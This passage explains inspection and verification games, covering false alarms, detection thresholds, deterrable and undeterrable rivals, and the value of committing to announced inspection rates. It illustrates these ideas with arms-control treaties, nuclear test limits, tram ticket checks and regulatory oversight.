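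## What do false alarms and undeterrable rivals do to the target?

The calculations so far have assumed that inspectors never accuse a party that complied. Nearly all of them have also assumed that some achievable detection probability would deter any rival. Both assumptions are optimistic, and relaxing them can change the target or make deterrence the wrong aim.

### How false alarms change the formula

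Suppose that an inspectee that complies still faces a false alarm with probability α, and that a false alarm costs it f in sanctions, lost trade or intrusive searches. Complying now pays −fα instead of 0, while violating still pays d − p(b + d). The inspectee does better by complying when

p > (d + fα)/(b + d).

Avenhaus gives the same condition in terms of the chance of missing a violation. With a penalty of 4 and a false-alarm cost of 2, a 10% false-alarm rate raises the required detection probability from 20% to 24% for a type that gains 1 from cheating, and from 75% to 76% for a type that gains 12.

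False alarms make harsher penalties less effective, because the penalties may also fall on the innocent. If a false accusation harms the accused as much as a true one, so that f = b, the required detection probability is α + (1 − α) × d/(b + d). This stays above α however large the penalty, so an inspector cannot deter anyone with something to gain unless it is more likely to accuse violators than compliers.

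*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) examines this choice between detection and punishment for a firm that audits applicants who may be gaming its selection rules. A firm that does not bear the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties and few audits, while a planner who counts that harm audits more and punishes less. The paper also finds that accuracy peaks at exactly the level of auditing that deters the cheats. Auditing beyond that level at first only flags honest applicants, and eventually they stop applying. The counterpart in arms control would be a State that means to comply but refuses to join the treaty.

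### Why more detection means more false alarms

The direct effect of α on the formula is small. The larger problem is that an inspector with a given set of instruments can usually raise p only by raising α too. The inspector has to choose an alarm threshold, the strength of evidence at which it accuses, and a lower threshold catches more violations but also accuses more parties that complied.

A graph of p against α for every possible threshold shows which combinations of the two a test can achieve. Engineers call it the receiver operating characteristic, and O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, calls it an identification curve. It runs from the corner where the inspector never accuses (both rates 0%) to the corner where it always accuses (both 100%). A worthless test gives a straight diagonal between these corners, and a better test gives a curve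 that bows further above it. The slope at any point is the likelihood ratio of the evidence at that threshold, which is how many times more probable that evidence is after a violation than after compliance. The curve flattens towards the right because the inspector accuses on increasingly weak evidence.

O'Neill uses the curve to criticise a rating system that US Defense Secretary Harold Brown described in 1979. US intelligence agencies gave "high confidence" to verification that had at least a 90% chance of detecting a violation. An inspector with no instruments could earn that rating by always announcing a violation.

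For a numerical case, take a measurement with normally distributed errors, and suppose that a violation shifts its average by 1.5 standard deviations, as in an example by Avenhaus and Krieger. With b = 4 and f = 2, the curve gives:

| False-alarm rate | Detection probability | Largest gain deterred |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 1.0 |
| 5% | 44% | 3.0 |
| 10% | 59% | 5.2 |
| 20% | 74% | 10.1 |
| 30% | 84% | 16.7 |

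Avenhaus and Krieger note that in practice inspectors adopt a conventional false-alarm rate such as 1% or 5%. With this test, a 1% rate is barely enough to deter a type that gains 1. Deterring a type that gains 12 takes a false-alarm rate of about 23%, which few treaty members would tolerate. An inspector who adopts a conventional rate from statistics is therefore also choosing which rivals to deter, perhaps without anyone noticing.

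The threshold can be political as well as technical. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) applies the same kind of curve to alliances that vote on whether to retaliate. Under a voting rule that makes retaliation easier, the alliance responds to more real attacks but is also more likely to retaliate after an accident or against the wrong country.

### Compliers, deterrable types and violators

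In *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, Weissenberger (1991) combined false alarms with doubt about the rival's motives. His example is a treaty that caps the yield of underground nuclear tests, such as the 150-kiloton limit that the United States and the Soviet Union had recently ratified. The inspector estimates the yield of each test from seismic data and accuses the other side if the estimate exceeds an alarm threshold.

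The inspectee belongs to one of three types, which differ in how they rank the four possible outcomes:

| Type | Best outcome | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complier | Compliance, no alarm | False alarm | Undetected violation | Detected violation |
| Deterrable | Undetected violation | Compliance, no alarm | Detected violation | False alarm |
| Violator | Undetected violation | Detected violation | Compliance, no alarm | False alarm |

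A complier obeys the treaty even if the inspector always accuses it. Some compliers would rather violate unnoticed than be falsely accused, but any test better than guessing keeps them compliant too. The violator has a negative penalty b, meaning it would rather cheat and be caught than comply and not be accused.

The deterrable type has a positive gain and a positive penalty, and Weissenberger also assumes that a false alarm hurts it more than a true one (f > b). Avenhaus assumes the opposite. They differ on what follows an accusation. If the treaty collapses, a State that cheated at least has its illegal weapons, while a State that complied has neither the weapons nor the treaty. If an investigation follows and clears the innocent, a false alarm hurts much less than a true one. Weissenberger's assumption seems right for a bilateral treaty without a trusted investigator, and Avenhaus's seems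 right for a treaty with a competent inspectorate.

The assumption limits deterrence. If f is smaller than b, an inspector with the test in the table above can in principle deter cheating, whatever the gain, by accusing nearly everybody. If f is larger than b, a deterrable type that expects an accusation anyway might as well cheat. The combinations of p and α that satisfy the condition for compliance form what Weissenberger calls the deterrence region. When f > b, this region is a triangle with corners at α = 0 and p = d/(b + d), at α = 0 and p = 1, and at α = b/f and p = 1. An inspector whose curve never enters the triangle cannot deter that inspectee.

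Weissenberger's example curve is p² + (1 − α)² = 1, a quarter circle. With b = 4 and f = 6, it deters the following gains:

| Violation gain | Required p with no false alarms | Lowest false-alarm rate that deters | Detection probability at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 3% | 23% |
| 2 | 33% | 10% | 43% |
| 3 | 43% | 20% | 60% |
| 4 | 50% | 40% | 80% |
| 5 | 56% | None | None |

An inspectee that would gain 5 is undeterrable here, even though the basic formula requires only a 56% chance of detection and the test can achieve far more. Any threshold strict enough to catch it that often also produces too many false alarms when it complies. Weissenberger therefore counts it as a violator, although it would comply under a better test. If the exponents in the curve are 4 instead of 2, the largest deterrable gain rises from 4 to about 63, and a type that gains 12 complies at a false-alarm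 rate of 12%. Better instruments can thus make some undeterrable rivals deterrable, but not those whose b is negative.

### When verification is worth the false alarms

The inspector must choose a threshold without knowing which type it faces. It assigns prior probability D to a deterrable inspectee and U to an undeterrable one, which leaves 1 − D − U for the complier. As in the basic game, the inspector loses a from a detected violation and c from a missed one, but it now also loses e from a false alarm. Weissenberger assumes that e < a < c, so the inspector prefers a false alarm to a detected violation, because in a false alarm nobody has broken the treaty.

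Consider the highest alarm threshold that still deters the deterrable type, and write α₁ and p₁ for its false-alarm rate and detection probability. At this threshold only the undeterrable type violates, so the inspector's expected loss is

U × [c − (c − a)p₁] + (1 − U) × eα₁.

If the inspector instead accepts every declaration without checking, both the deterrable and the undeterrable types violate, and it loses (U + D) × c. Verification is better when

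D × c + U × (c − a)p₁ > (1 − U) × eα₁.

The left side measures the violations that inspection prevents and the damage it limits by catching the others, and the right side measures the harm from accusing the innocent.

If there is no undeterrable type, U is zero and the rule becomes D > eα₁/c. (One passage of Weissenberger's paper says this case has no compliers, but its formulas are for a prior without violators.) He plots a case in which a false alarm is 90% as bad as a missed violation. If deterrence requires a false-alarm rate of 20%, the inspector should verify only if the probability of the deterrable type is above 0.9 × 0.2 = 18%. If a false alarm is half as bad as a missed violation, the threshold is 10%.

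If the inspectee is either a complier or a violator, D is zero and the rule becomes

U/(1 − U) > eα₁ / [(c − a)p₁].

Suppose the inspector loses 100 from a missed violation, 70 from a detected one and 30 from a false alarm, the ratios in Weissenberger's main example. Suppose also that the false alarm probability α₁ is 20% and the detection probability p₁ is 60%. If there is no violator type, verification is worthwhile when the deterrable type has a probability above 6%. If there is no deterrable type, the violator must have a probability above 25%. The violator's threshold is about four times as high because deterring a violation avoids a loss of 100, whereas catching one reduces the loss by only 30, and the inspector catches only 60% of violators.

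An undeterrable type usually affects the decision whether to verify more than the choice of alarm threshold. In this example, lowering the threshold further than deterrence requires, to catch more violators, is worthwhile only if U is above about 43%. Below that, the best threshold depends only on the deterrable type, and the inspector accepts that the undeterrable type will cheat and often escape detection. An undeterrable type is a bigger problem for an inspector with a fixed tolerance for violations, because if U is 10%, no detection probability can keep the chance of violation below 5%.

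### Giving up deterrence

Verifying without trying to deter is a third possibility. Weissenberger calls it the Bayes solution. The inspector treats the chance of violation as fixed, like the chance of rain, and accuses only when the evidence is strong enough to outweigh its prior belief in compliance. With no undeterrable type, the inspector should accuse if the likelihood ratio of the evidence is above

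(1 − D)e / [D(c − a)].

In the example, e and c − a are both 30, so this is (1 − D)/D. If D is 6%, the inspector should demand evidence almost 16 times as probable after a violation as after compliance. But to deter violations, it must accuse when the ratio is only 1.33.

The two approaches lead to very different systems. On Weissenberger's curve, the expected losses are:

| Chance of deterrable type | Bayes detection probability | Bayes false-alarm rate | Loss without verification | Loss under Bayes solution | Loss with deterrence |
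|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3% | 0.05% | 3.0 | 2.99 | 6.0 |
| 6% | 6% | 0.2% | 6.0 | 5.94 | 6.0 |
| 10% | 11% | 0.6% | 10.0 | 9.8 | 6.0 |
| 15% | 17% | 1.5% | 15.0 | 14.6 | 6.0 |
| 30% | 39% | 8% | 30.0 | 28.2 | 6.0 |

Deterrence is the best choice once D exceeds 6.1%. Below that, the Bayes solution is best, but it is hardly better than doing nothing. Weissenberger also notices this and concludes that when compliance is very likely, it may not matter much whether the inspector verifies in this way or not at all.

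He finds that not verifying is strictly best only when catching a violation does nothing to limit the damage (a = c). Otherwise the inspector can set the threshold so high that it almost never accuses an innocent party and still catch an occasional violator. But the only drawback of verification in his model is false alarms. Including the cost of seismic stations and inspectors' salaries would eliminate the saving of 0.06 at D = 6%. A real inspector in this position should probably either pay for enough verification to deter cheating or do none, unless detection has some other use, such as giving time to respond.

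### A margin against error

Here too, slightly too little detection raises the expected loss much more than slightly too much. In the example, a false-alarm rate of 20% deters gains up to 3. If D is 10%, the expected loss is 6 when the deterrable type complies, but 13.6 if its gain is slightly above 3 and it violates. A false-alarm rate of 25% deters gains up to 3.4 and raises the expected loss only from 6 to 7.5.

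Weissenberger gives this asymmetry as a reason for "excess deterrence", a design that makes compliance clearly better for the inspectee than violation. In the example, such a margin is worthwhile if the inspector sees at least a 20% chance that the true gain lies between 3 and 3.4. The design with the greatest margin for an inspectee that gains 3 has a false-alarm rate of 35% and a detection probability of 76%. In *Deterrence and the design of treaty verification systems* (1992), Weissenberger also chooses the treaty limits and the verification system together, since a looser limit may be easier to verify.

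False alarms limit the margin. Without them, an inspector could always deter a larger gain by increasing detection. Here the largest gain deterred rises to 4 at a false-alarm rate of 40%, then falls to about 3.5 at 50%, because compliance becomes less attractive faster than violation does. To deter a gain above 4, the inspector needs a better test or a larger penalty.

Weissenberger drops the margin when he introduces types, arguing that the prior now accounts for uncertainty about the rival. This is only partly convincing, because his prior covers doubt about which kind of rival the inspector faces but includes just one deterrable type, whose payoffs are known exactly. The loss still jumps at that type's threshold, so an inspector unsure whether the deterrable type gains 3 or 3.4 needs the margin as much as before.

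### Relaxing verification after the Cold War

Weissenberger finished the paper in January 1991, when American views of the Soviet Union were changing fast, and he connects his results to a debate about whether strict verification was still necessary. Kenneth Adelman, who had directed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency under President Reagan, had come to prefer arms control without formal agreements, and so without elaborate verification. Antonia and Abram Chayes described a shift from "hyper-vigilance", with its strict verification and punishment, towards building confidence and settling disputes.

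In the model, relaxing verification makes sense when D falls below eα₁/c. Weissenberger thinks the main reason for the new views was greater trust in the Soviet Union, which in his terms means a higher probability that it was a complier. He hoped the model would let officials weigh the "new" Soviet Union against the chance that the "old" one would return.

Another argument reaches the same conclusion without relying on trust. Reason's *Good Sense, Bad Delivery* (1990), a review of Adelman's book on arms control, reports Adelman's view that arms control matters far less than most people think. If he is right, c is small, and a smaller c raises the break-even probability even if the Soviet Union is as likely to cheat as ever. If an alarm leads to consultation rather than a public accusation, as in the Chayeses' approach, e and f both fall, and the inspector can use a more sensitive threshold.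 But the penalty b may also fall, which makes deterrence harder. So an official could accept Weissenberger's model and still reject some of the arguments for relaxation.

The evidence for a change in D is also hard to interpret. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) noted that the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations reported excellent compliance with the SALT agreements on strategic weapons, and that the Reagan administration rejected those reports on the same evidence. Officials with different priors or policy goals could disagree about the same data.

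Later experience has not settled the matter. The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, signed three nuclear treaties with extensive verification: the INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles, START I and New START. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds only one allegation by either government of a serious secret violation of any of them. It came 26 years after the INF Treaty entered into force, when the United States accused Russia of secretly developing and flight-testing a banned missile. The long period without such an allegation is consistent with a complier, but also with a deterrable type that the inspections deterred. The accusation suggests that a judgment about a rival's type can become outdated while a treaty is still in force.

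### Would the inspector act on its own alarms?

Weissenberger's deterring design depends on the inspector accusing whenever the evidence passes the threshold. He acknowledges that once the other side complies, the inspector would be tempted to stop accusing, but he assumes it must accuse anyway.

This is a demanding assumption. If the prior contains only compliers and deterrable types, nobody violates under the deterring design, so every alarm is false and an inspector that trusts its own analysis would ignore them all. Now suppose that U is 5%, with the same test as before. Out of 100 inspectees, the inspector would on average accuse 3 of the 5 violators and 19 of the 95 others, so an accused party has only a 14% chance of being guilty. A false accusation lowers the inspector's payoff by 30 and a correct one raises it by 30, so the inspector gains from accusing only if that chance is above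 50%. It would therefore prefer to stay silent, and a rival that can work this out may not believe the threat.

The temptation disappears only if violations are fairly common. The inspector breaks even on acting on its alarms when U is 25%, the same break-even figure as for verifying when the inspectee is either a complier or a violator. U would have to be about 43% for the inspector to act willingly on the weakest alarm, one that barely passes the threshold.

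Avenhaus obtains the same expression for a rival whose payoffs are known, when the inspector is free to decide whether to verify. The cost of false alarms then rules out full compliance, as the cost of inspecting did in the basic game. In equilibrium, the rival violates with probability eα / [eα + (c − a)p]. With the numbers used here, this is 25%, compared with zero if the inspector can commit in advance. The exact figure depends on invented costs, but the comparison shows how much Weissenberger's result depends on that commitment.

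### Better tests can leave more doubt

O'Neill does not assume that the inspector keeps its word. He argues that a sensible government would not accuse a rival it believes innocent unless something forced it to, and that anyone who models such a mechanism should identify it. In his game, the inspector sees the evidence and then does what is best for itself.

O'Neill was arguing against Reagan administration officials who demanded verification that would produce as little ambiguity as possible. In 1987 the administration alleged twelve Soviet violations or likely violations of arms agreements. O'Neill compared the list with a reply from the Arms Control Association, an American group that supports arms control, and counted six cases in which the dispute was mainly about the facts. But he thinks the officials drew the wrong lesson, because a better test can leave the inspector less certain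 when an alarm sounds.

His example uses a prior like those discussed earlier, with the violation gain equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The penalty is 1, and a false alarm doesn't reduce the inspectee's payoff. The inspector gets 1 if it doesn't accuse a compliant inspectee, −1 if it doesn't accuse a violator, and 0 if it accuses either. The test gives one of two signals, "guilty" or "innocent".

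| | Original test | Better test |
|---|---|---|
| "Guilty" signal after a violation | 30% | 76% |
| "Guilty" signal after compliance | 20% | 10% |
| Chance of violation before the signal | 53% | 12% |
| Chance of violation after a "guilty" signal | 63% | 50% |
| Chance of violation after an "innocent" signal | 50% | 3% |

With the better test, a "guilty" signal leaves the inspector only 50% sure that a violation occurred. The signal is much stronger evidence than before, since it is 7.6 times more likely after a violation than after compliance, compared with 1.5 times for the original test. But the inspector also knows that few inspectees would cheat against such a test, and the two effects cancel out. The better test still improves assurance as well as deterrence, because the chance that a violation happens and the inspector lets it pass falls from 36% to 6%.

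The example also shows what the inspector loses by being unable to commit. With the better test, it accuses after 62% of "guilty" signals, which gives a detection probability of 47% and deters gains up to 0.88, leaving a 12% chance of violation. It can't credibly accuse every time, because then nobody would cheat and every accusation would be false. If it were bound to accuse after 66% of the signals, the detection probability would reach 50%, which is enough to deter even the largest possible gain and eliminate violations.

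A better test can even lead to slightly more cheating. In another of O'Neill's examples, with different payoffs, the original test signals guilt after 44% of violations and 20% of compliant behavior, and the improved one after 46% and 10%. The improved test is especially good for an inspector that accuses rarely, a property O'Neill calls "sluggish". He suggests that adding the right to drill for radioactivity after a suspicious seismic signal would improve a test in this way, since drilling would clear almost every innocent party but might still miss some explosions. The inspector responds by becoming more cautious. Its rate of false accusations falls from 24% to 10%, its detection probability falls from 46.7% to 46.2%, and the chance of violation rises from 12.5% to 14.3%. Both sides prefer the improved test, though it would be rejected if judged only by the amount of cheating.

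## Does it matter whether the inspector announces its inspection rate?

O'Neill's inspector decides whether to accuse only after seeing the evidence. Many inspectors are also free to decide, at an earlier step, whether to inspect at all. Announcing an inspection rate matters if it takes that freedom away. The announcement only has to give the probability of inspection. A tram company, for example, can publish that it checks 5% of passengers without saying which trams its inspectors will board.

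### What ticket inspectors earn

In Avenhaus's ticket-control model, the company does not announce its inspection rate. The company and the passenger each choose without knowing the other's choice, which is called simultaneous play. In the tram example, the company checks 5% of passengers (the 3-euro fare divided by the 60-euro fine), and 2% of passengers dodge the fare (the 1.20-euro cost of a check divided by the fine).

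In the model, a passenger who pays brings in 3 euros. A dodger brings in 60 euros one time in 20, which also averages 3 euros. After paying for the checks, the company keeps 2.94 euros per passenger whether 2% of them dodge or none do. If it committed to checking slightly more than 5% of passengers, all of them would pay, but the company would be no richer. Announcing the rate therefore doesn't benefit an inspector that cares only about money, but it does benefit one that minds the violation itself, such as a treaty inspector, which is worse off after a detected violation than after compliance.

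The same arithmetic applies to the Munich treasurer's complaint that inspectors brought in only half of what they cost. In the example, this would mean that 1% of the passengers they checked were dodging instead of 2%. Avenhaus attributes the shortfall to dodgers recognising the inspectors and to the inspectors taking too little account of differences in how often, when and for how long people travel. But revenue from fines also falls when more passengers pay their fares, and if everybody paid there would be no fines at all. A company that cut its checks because fines didn't cover their cost would soon have more dodgers. Like the treasurer, an inspector without commitment judges checks by whether they recover their cost, and does so every day.

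### Unknown gains and no commitment

The rival in the earlier example has a possible gain of −1, 1 or 12, with prior probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% respectively. Catching a violation saves the inspector 80 and certain detection costs 20, so an inspector that is free to choose whether to inspect will do so only if it thinks the chance of a violation is at least 20/80, or 25%.

If the inspector never inspected, 30% of rivals would violate, which is enough to make inspection worthwhile. If it detected more than 20% of violations, the low-gain type would comply, the chance of violation would fall to 10%, and the inspector would want to stop inspecting. In equilibrium, the inspector detects 20% of violations, which leaves the low-gain type indifferent between violating and complying, and that type violates three times in four. The high-gain type always violates, so the overall chance of violation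 is 25%, which leaves the inspector indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting.

An inspector that could commit would also choose a 20% inspection rate, but would face only a 10% chance of violation. Both inspectors spend 4 on inspection, but the expected loss is 25 without commitment and 12.4 with it. The entire difference comes from the low-gain type, which complies if it is sure that the inspector will not lower the rate.

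As in the tram example, each side's payoffs determine the other side's behavior. The inspector's payoffs set the violation rate at 25%, provided that at least 25% of rivals would violate if nobody inspected. The inspection rate depends on the gain of the marginal type, which is indifferent between violating and complying. This is the type at which the probabilities, added from the largest possible gain downward, reach 25%. The quantile rule works the same way, except that an inspector with commitment can choose what rate of violations to tolerate.

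The effect of commitment depends on the prior:

| Chance of low-gain type | Chance of high-gain type | Detection, no commitment | Violations, no commitment | Loss, no commitment | Detection, commitment | Violations, commitment | Loss, commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 20% | 25% | 25 | 20% | 10% | 12.4 |
| 12% | 10% | 0% | 22% | 22 | 20% | 10% | 12.4 |
| 20% | 30% | 75% | 25% | 25 | 75% | 0% | 15 |
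| 3% | 1% | 0% | 4% | 4 | 0% | 4% | 4 |

When the prior probability that the rival is a would-be violator is 22%, an inspector without commitment doesn't inspect at all, and every would-be violator violates. The chance of an undetected violation is therefore 22%, compared with 20% in the first row, even though this rival is more trustworthy. When the prior probability of a would-be violator is only 4%, commitment makes no difference, because inspection would cost more than the violations it prevented.

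*Relational Enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) opens with a case in which trust seems to have crowded out oversight. From the early 2000s, the US Federal Aviation Administration increasingly let manufacturers certify their own planes to save money, and by 2018 Boeing was certifying nearly all of its own work. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX then killed 346 people, and a congressional investigation blamed them largely on "grossly insufficient oversight". Oversight could lapse this way even if the agency did not think Boeing was perfectly safe, because it only had to think that the next inspection was not worth the cost.

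The inspector detects 20% of violations with or without commitment partly because the two possible gains, 1 and 12, are so far apart. If the gain instead follows the exponential distribution used earlier, with a mean of 4, and the costs are the same, the inspector without commitment detects 58% of violations and again faces a 25% chance of violation. With commitment, its best detection probability is about 79%, which cuts the chance of violation to about 2% and the expected loss from 25 to 17. Commitment leads the inspector to inspect more in this case because each increase in inspection deters some additional rivals.

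### Harsher penalties and better instruments

Without commitment, a heavier penalty may not reduce violations. If the penalty in the three-type example rises from 4 to 12, a detection probability of 8% is enough to make the low-gain type indifferent. The inspector therefore lowers detection to 8%. The chance of violation stays at 25%, so the chance of an undetected violation rises from 20% to 23%. An inspector with commitment would instead raise detection to 50%, which under the heavier penalty deters even the high-gain type, and its expected loss would fall from 12.4 to 10.

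Spengler (2014), in *Detection and Deterrence in the Economics of Corruption*, extends inspection games to three players and tests one version experimentally. In an earlier paper, Spengler traces the result about penalties to the political scientist George Tsebelis, who was answering the economist Gary Becker's argument for combining the heaviest penalties with the least detection effort. Tsebelis replied that this works only if the detection probability is fixed, not if inspectors adjust it in response to the offence rate. Both can be right, because Becker's argument applies when the inspector has committed to a rate, and Tsebelis's applies when it has not. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, find the same tension when one AI model audits another's answers, because stronger penalties for bad answers also weaken the incentive to audit.

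Better instruments have a similar effect. *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection* (Wittman, 1989) lists several paradoxes of information, one of which is that the better the verification technology, the less often the inspector will use it.

A variation on the example shows how this can happen. Suppose that a visit costs 15 and uncovers a violation 75% of the time, so that detection costs the same as before. A new instrument then raises the success rate to 100% at the same cost per visit. Without commitment, a 20% chance of detection still keeps the low-gain type indifferent between violating and complying, so the inspector visits 20% of the time instead of 27%. The violation rate also falls, from 25% to 19%, because a visit is now worth its cost at a lower chance of violation. A drop in visits therefore does not mean that the instrument has failed.

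If the inspector can commit to an inspection rate, the paradox can disappear. Before the sensor is improved, the inspector's best plan is a 20% chance of detection, which requires visiting 27% of the time. With the better sensor, deterring the high-gain type costs 11.25, while staying at 20% detection has an expected loss of 11.4. The inspector therefore visits 75% of the time, and nobody violates. Someone deciding whether to pay for a better sensor should ask how the inspector will use it, since the same sensor may lead to many more visits or somewhat fewer.

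### Inspector leadership

Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, observes that the inspector can announce its mixed strategy in advance, but the other side has already promised to do its duty and so cannot openly threaten to cheat. Game theorists now call the inspector's advantage inspector leadership. A game in which one side commits first and the other responds is called a Stackelberg game, after an economist who studied markets with a dominant firm.

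In the simplest case, with one inspectee whose payoffs are known, the inspector announces the same rate it would have used without an announcement. *Recursive Inspection Games* describes the announcement as committing to a "roulette wheel" whose odds the inspectee can verify. At that rate, the inspectee is indifferent between violating and complying. It violates some of the time when the rate is unannounced (the simultaneous game), but always complies when the rate is announced (the leadership game).

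An inspectee who is indifferent between complying and violating will comply in equilibrium. *Recursive Inspection Games* credits the explanation to *Inspector leadership with incomplete information* (1991), by Avenhaus, Akira Okada and Shmuel Zamir. If the inspectee violated when indifferent, the inspector could do better by announcing a very slightly higher rate, which would make compliance strictly better for the inspectee, so the original outcome would not be an equilibrium. In the three-type example, announcing 21% instead of 20% raises the expected loss only from 12.4 to 12.5. A real inspector should accept this increase and more, given the margins for error discussed earlier.

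When the inspectee could be one of several types, the inspector announces a single rate and each type responds in its own way. This is a Bayesian Stackelberg game, as was the earlier search for the detection probability with the lowest expected loss. Having the option to move first cannot hurt the inspector. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010) prove in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* that a leader's equilibrium payoffs are at least as high as those it could get in simultaneous play. Their result covers two-player games, but it applies here because Harsanyi's lottery turns a game with unknown types into a two-player game in which the inspectee's strategy specifies what each possible type would do.

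Kilgour and Brams (1992), in *Putting the Other Side “On Notice” Can Induce Compliance in Arms Control*, compare simultaneous play with an announced inspection strategy in a model where an inspection may miss a violation. The simultaneous game has three possible equilibria, none of which guarantees compliance. An inspector that announces its strategy and credibly commits to it can deter violation with certainty, but only if the chance that an inspection detects a violation is above a threshold.

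Kilgour and Brams also find that leadership generally benefits both sides. The inspectee benefits less in the simpler models. In the three-type example, the low-gain type averages zero and the high-gain type 8.8 whether or not the inspector commits, and in *Recursive Inspection Games* the inspectee gets the same payoff either way. If both sides gain from the commitment, each has a reason to propose including it in a treaty. If only the inspector gains, it may have to offer something in return, although an inspectee that doesn't lose by it has little reason to oppose it.

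Nuclear safeguards were an early application of the idea. *Decision procedures for safeguards systems* (1990) mostly covers work in that area and draws the same contrast between unannounced and announced procedures.

Inspectors can announce what will trigger an alarm as well as how often they will inspect. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) have the inspector state before the first measurement which readings will make it raise an alarm. The inspectee then decides whether to violate and how to spread the violation over time, and neither side can change its plan afterwards. If the timing of an alarm doesn't matter, the inspectee needs to know only the overall chance that a violation escapes detection and the overall chance of a false alarm. If timing matters, Avenhaus and Okada show that the inspector can judge its procedure by the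 average wait for an alarm when the inspectee violates and when it complies. Statisticians already use these averages to monitor industrial processes, so an inspectorate would not have to invent a new standard.

Avenhaus and Okada write that various international safeguards systems use the leadership principle. This is true in the sense that inspectorates tell States about their procedures. But the theory also requires that inspectorates be unable to depart from those procedures, which publishing them does not ensure.

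### A promise of so many visits

An inspector might commit to a number of visits instead of a probability. A number is easier to write into a treaty and to check, but it gives weaker protection if the inspectee can count the visits already made.

Take Dresher's game again, with a gain and penalty of 1 each, where the inspector does best to use its one inspection in the first of the two periods with probability one third. Suppose also that a detected violation is half as bad for the inspector as a missed one. The formulas in *Recursive Inspection Games* then give the following results:

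| | No commitment | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of violation in the first period | 67% | 0% |
| Chance of violation in either period | 78% | 33% |
| Chance of an undetected violation | 56% | 33% |
| Inspector's expected loss | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Commitment halves the inspector's loss but does not eliminate cheating. The inspectee complies as long as an inspection remains. One time in three, the inspector uses its inspection in the first period, and the inspectee then cheats in the second. The inspector never catches a violation, because every violation happens after the last inspection.

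A promised frequency avoids this. Suppose the inspector tosses a coin in each period and inspects if it comes up heads. It still makes one inspection on average, but the inspectee faces a 50% chance of detection in both periods, whatever happened before. With a gain and penalty of 1, that is exactly the required detection probability, so the inspectee has no reason to cheat in either period. The workload becomes irregular, since one time in four the inspector makes two visits and one time in four it makes none. An inspectorate with many sites can handle this easily, because the busy sites and the quiet ones roughly balance. *Recursive Inspection Games* suggests something similar as an extension of its model, in which a treaty fixes an overall inspection frequency and uses a public randomisation device.

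### Can a State keep such a promise?

Once the low-gain type believes the announcement, the inspector has an incentive to break it. At a 10% chance of violation, inspecting at 20% costs 4 and saves only 1.6, so an inspector that secretly stopped would lower its expected loss from 12.4 to 10. It could do even better by announcing 75% and never inspecting. If everyone believed the announcement, nobody would cheat and the inspector would lose nothing. An announcement alone therefore shouldn't persuade a rival, because an inspector that didn't plan to inspect would make the same one.

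Reputation can help if the inspector deals with many inspectees over time. Suppose it faces a new one each year, drawn from the same prior, and each can see whether the inspector kept its promise to earlier ones. Breaking the promise saves 2.4 once. If nobody believes the inspector afterwards, it is back in the simultaneous game and loses an extra 12.6 every year. Keeping the promise is then worthwhile if the inspector gives each year at least 16% of the weight it gives the year before, a condition that even a government focused mainly on the next election could meet.

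It is hard to tell whether an inspector has kept to its announced rate. An inspector with ten sites and a 20% chance of visiting each will visit none of them in about 11% of years, just by luck. With 100 sites, a year without visits would show that the inspector had broken its promise, but a smaller cut would be harder to detect. The low-gain type cheats if the rate falls to 15%, which would mean about 15 visits instead of 20. An inspector that kept to 20% would also make 15 or fewer visits in about one year in eight.

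Wagner and Knoepfle avoid this problem by replacing random inspections with predictable ones. In their theoretical model, the regulator cannot commit to inspecting, and each inspection is costly. A firm that stops trying to comply stays compliant for a while, then falls out of compliance at a random moment and remains so. The regulator inspects at regular intervals. If it skips an inspection, the firm notices at once, concludes that the regulator is no longer vigilant, and stops trying. To prevent this, the regulator keeps inspecting, and the firm makes its best effort throughout.

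The firm also reports its own failures. While it admits to being out of compliance, it pays a steady fine but is not inspected, and the fine is lower if it reports early than if it is caught. Without this discount, a firm might hide a failure, hoping to fix it before the next inspection.

Predictable inspections work here because non-compliance lasts. A firm with a faulty safety system on Monday will probably still have it when the inspector arrives on Friday. Some arms violations also last, such as building a large plant that is hard to dismantle. But if a State can move a forbidden item out of a building the night before a visit, a published timetable would help it avoid detection.

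For violations that leave no lasting trace, Wagner and Knoepfle point to earlier work by Elchanan Ben-Porath and Michael Kahneman. In that model, the inspectee cannot see inspections, and an inspection can find a violation only if both happen at the same moment. Some violations then have to occur, because they show that the inspector is doing its job. Violations become rare only when both sides care a great deal about the future. A treaty may come close to this if its members expect it to last for decades, but it will not if a new government might abandon it.

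Predictable inspections are also more expensive in Wagner and Knoepfle's model, where a regulator that could commit to random inspections would spend less on them. They suggest two ways of getting some of this benefit without relying on the regulator's word. One is to have one office plan the inspections and another carry them out. The other is for the regulator to draw its sample at random and publish records that anyone can verify.

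### Quotas, lotteries and machines

A treaty quota makes the inspector's promise credible only if it sets a minimum number of visits. If the treaty only sets a maximum, an inspector that sees no point in visits can make fewer, and the low-gain type knows it. A minimum is easy to monitor, but it has the same weakness as Dresher's game if the inspectee can tell when the inspector has made all the required visits.

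A public lottery solves more of the problem. If both sides watch the draw and the treaty obliges the inspector to visit the sites selected, a missed visit is obvious, and nobody has to judge whether 15 visits out of 100 was bad luck. The draw has to take place shortly before the visits, or the inspectee will have time to hide what it is doing. The lottery also covers only visits to sites on the list. And a government can still send inspectors who do not look very hard, which is much harder to detect than a missed visit.

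With automatic monitoring, the inspector instead pays most of the cost in advance. Suppose that of the 20 that certain detection costs in the example, 18 goes on installing cameras and sensors and 2 on running them and reviewing the results. Once the inspector has installed enough for 20% detection, running the system costs 2 per unit of detection, while the chance of catching the high-gain type saves 8. The inspector therefore keeps the system on without having promised to. The low-gain type can work this out and complies, so the inspector's expected loss is 12.4, the same as with full commitment.

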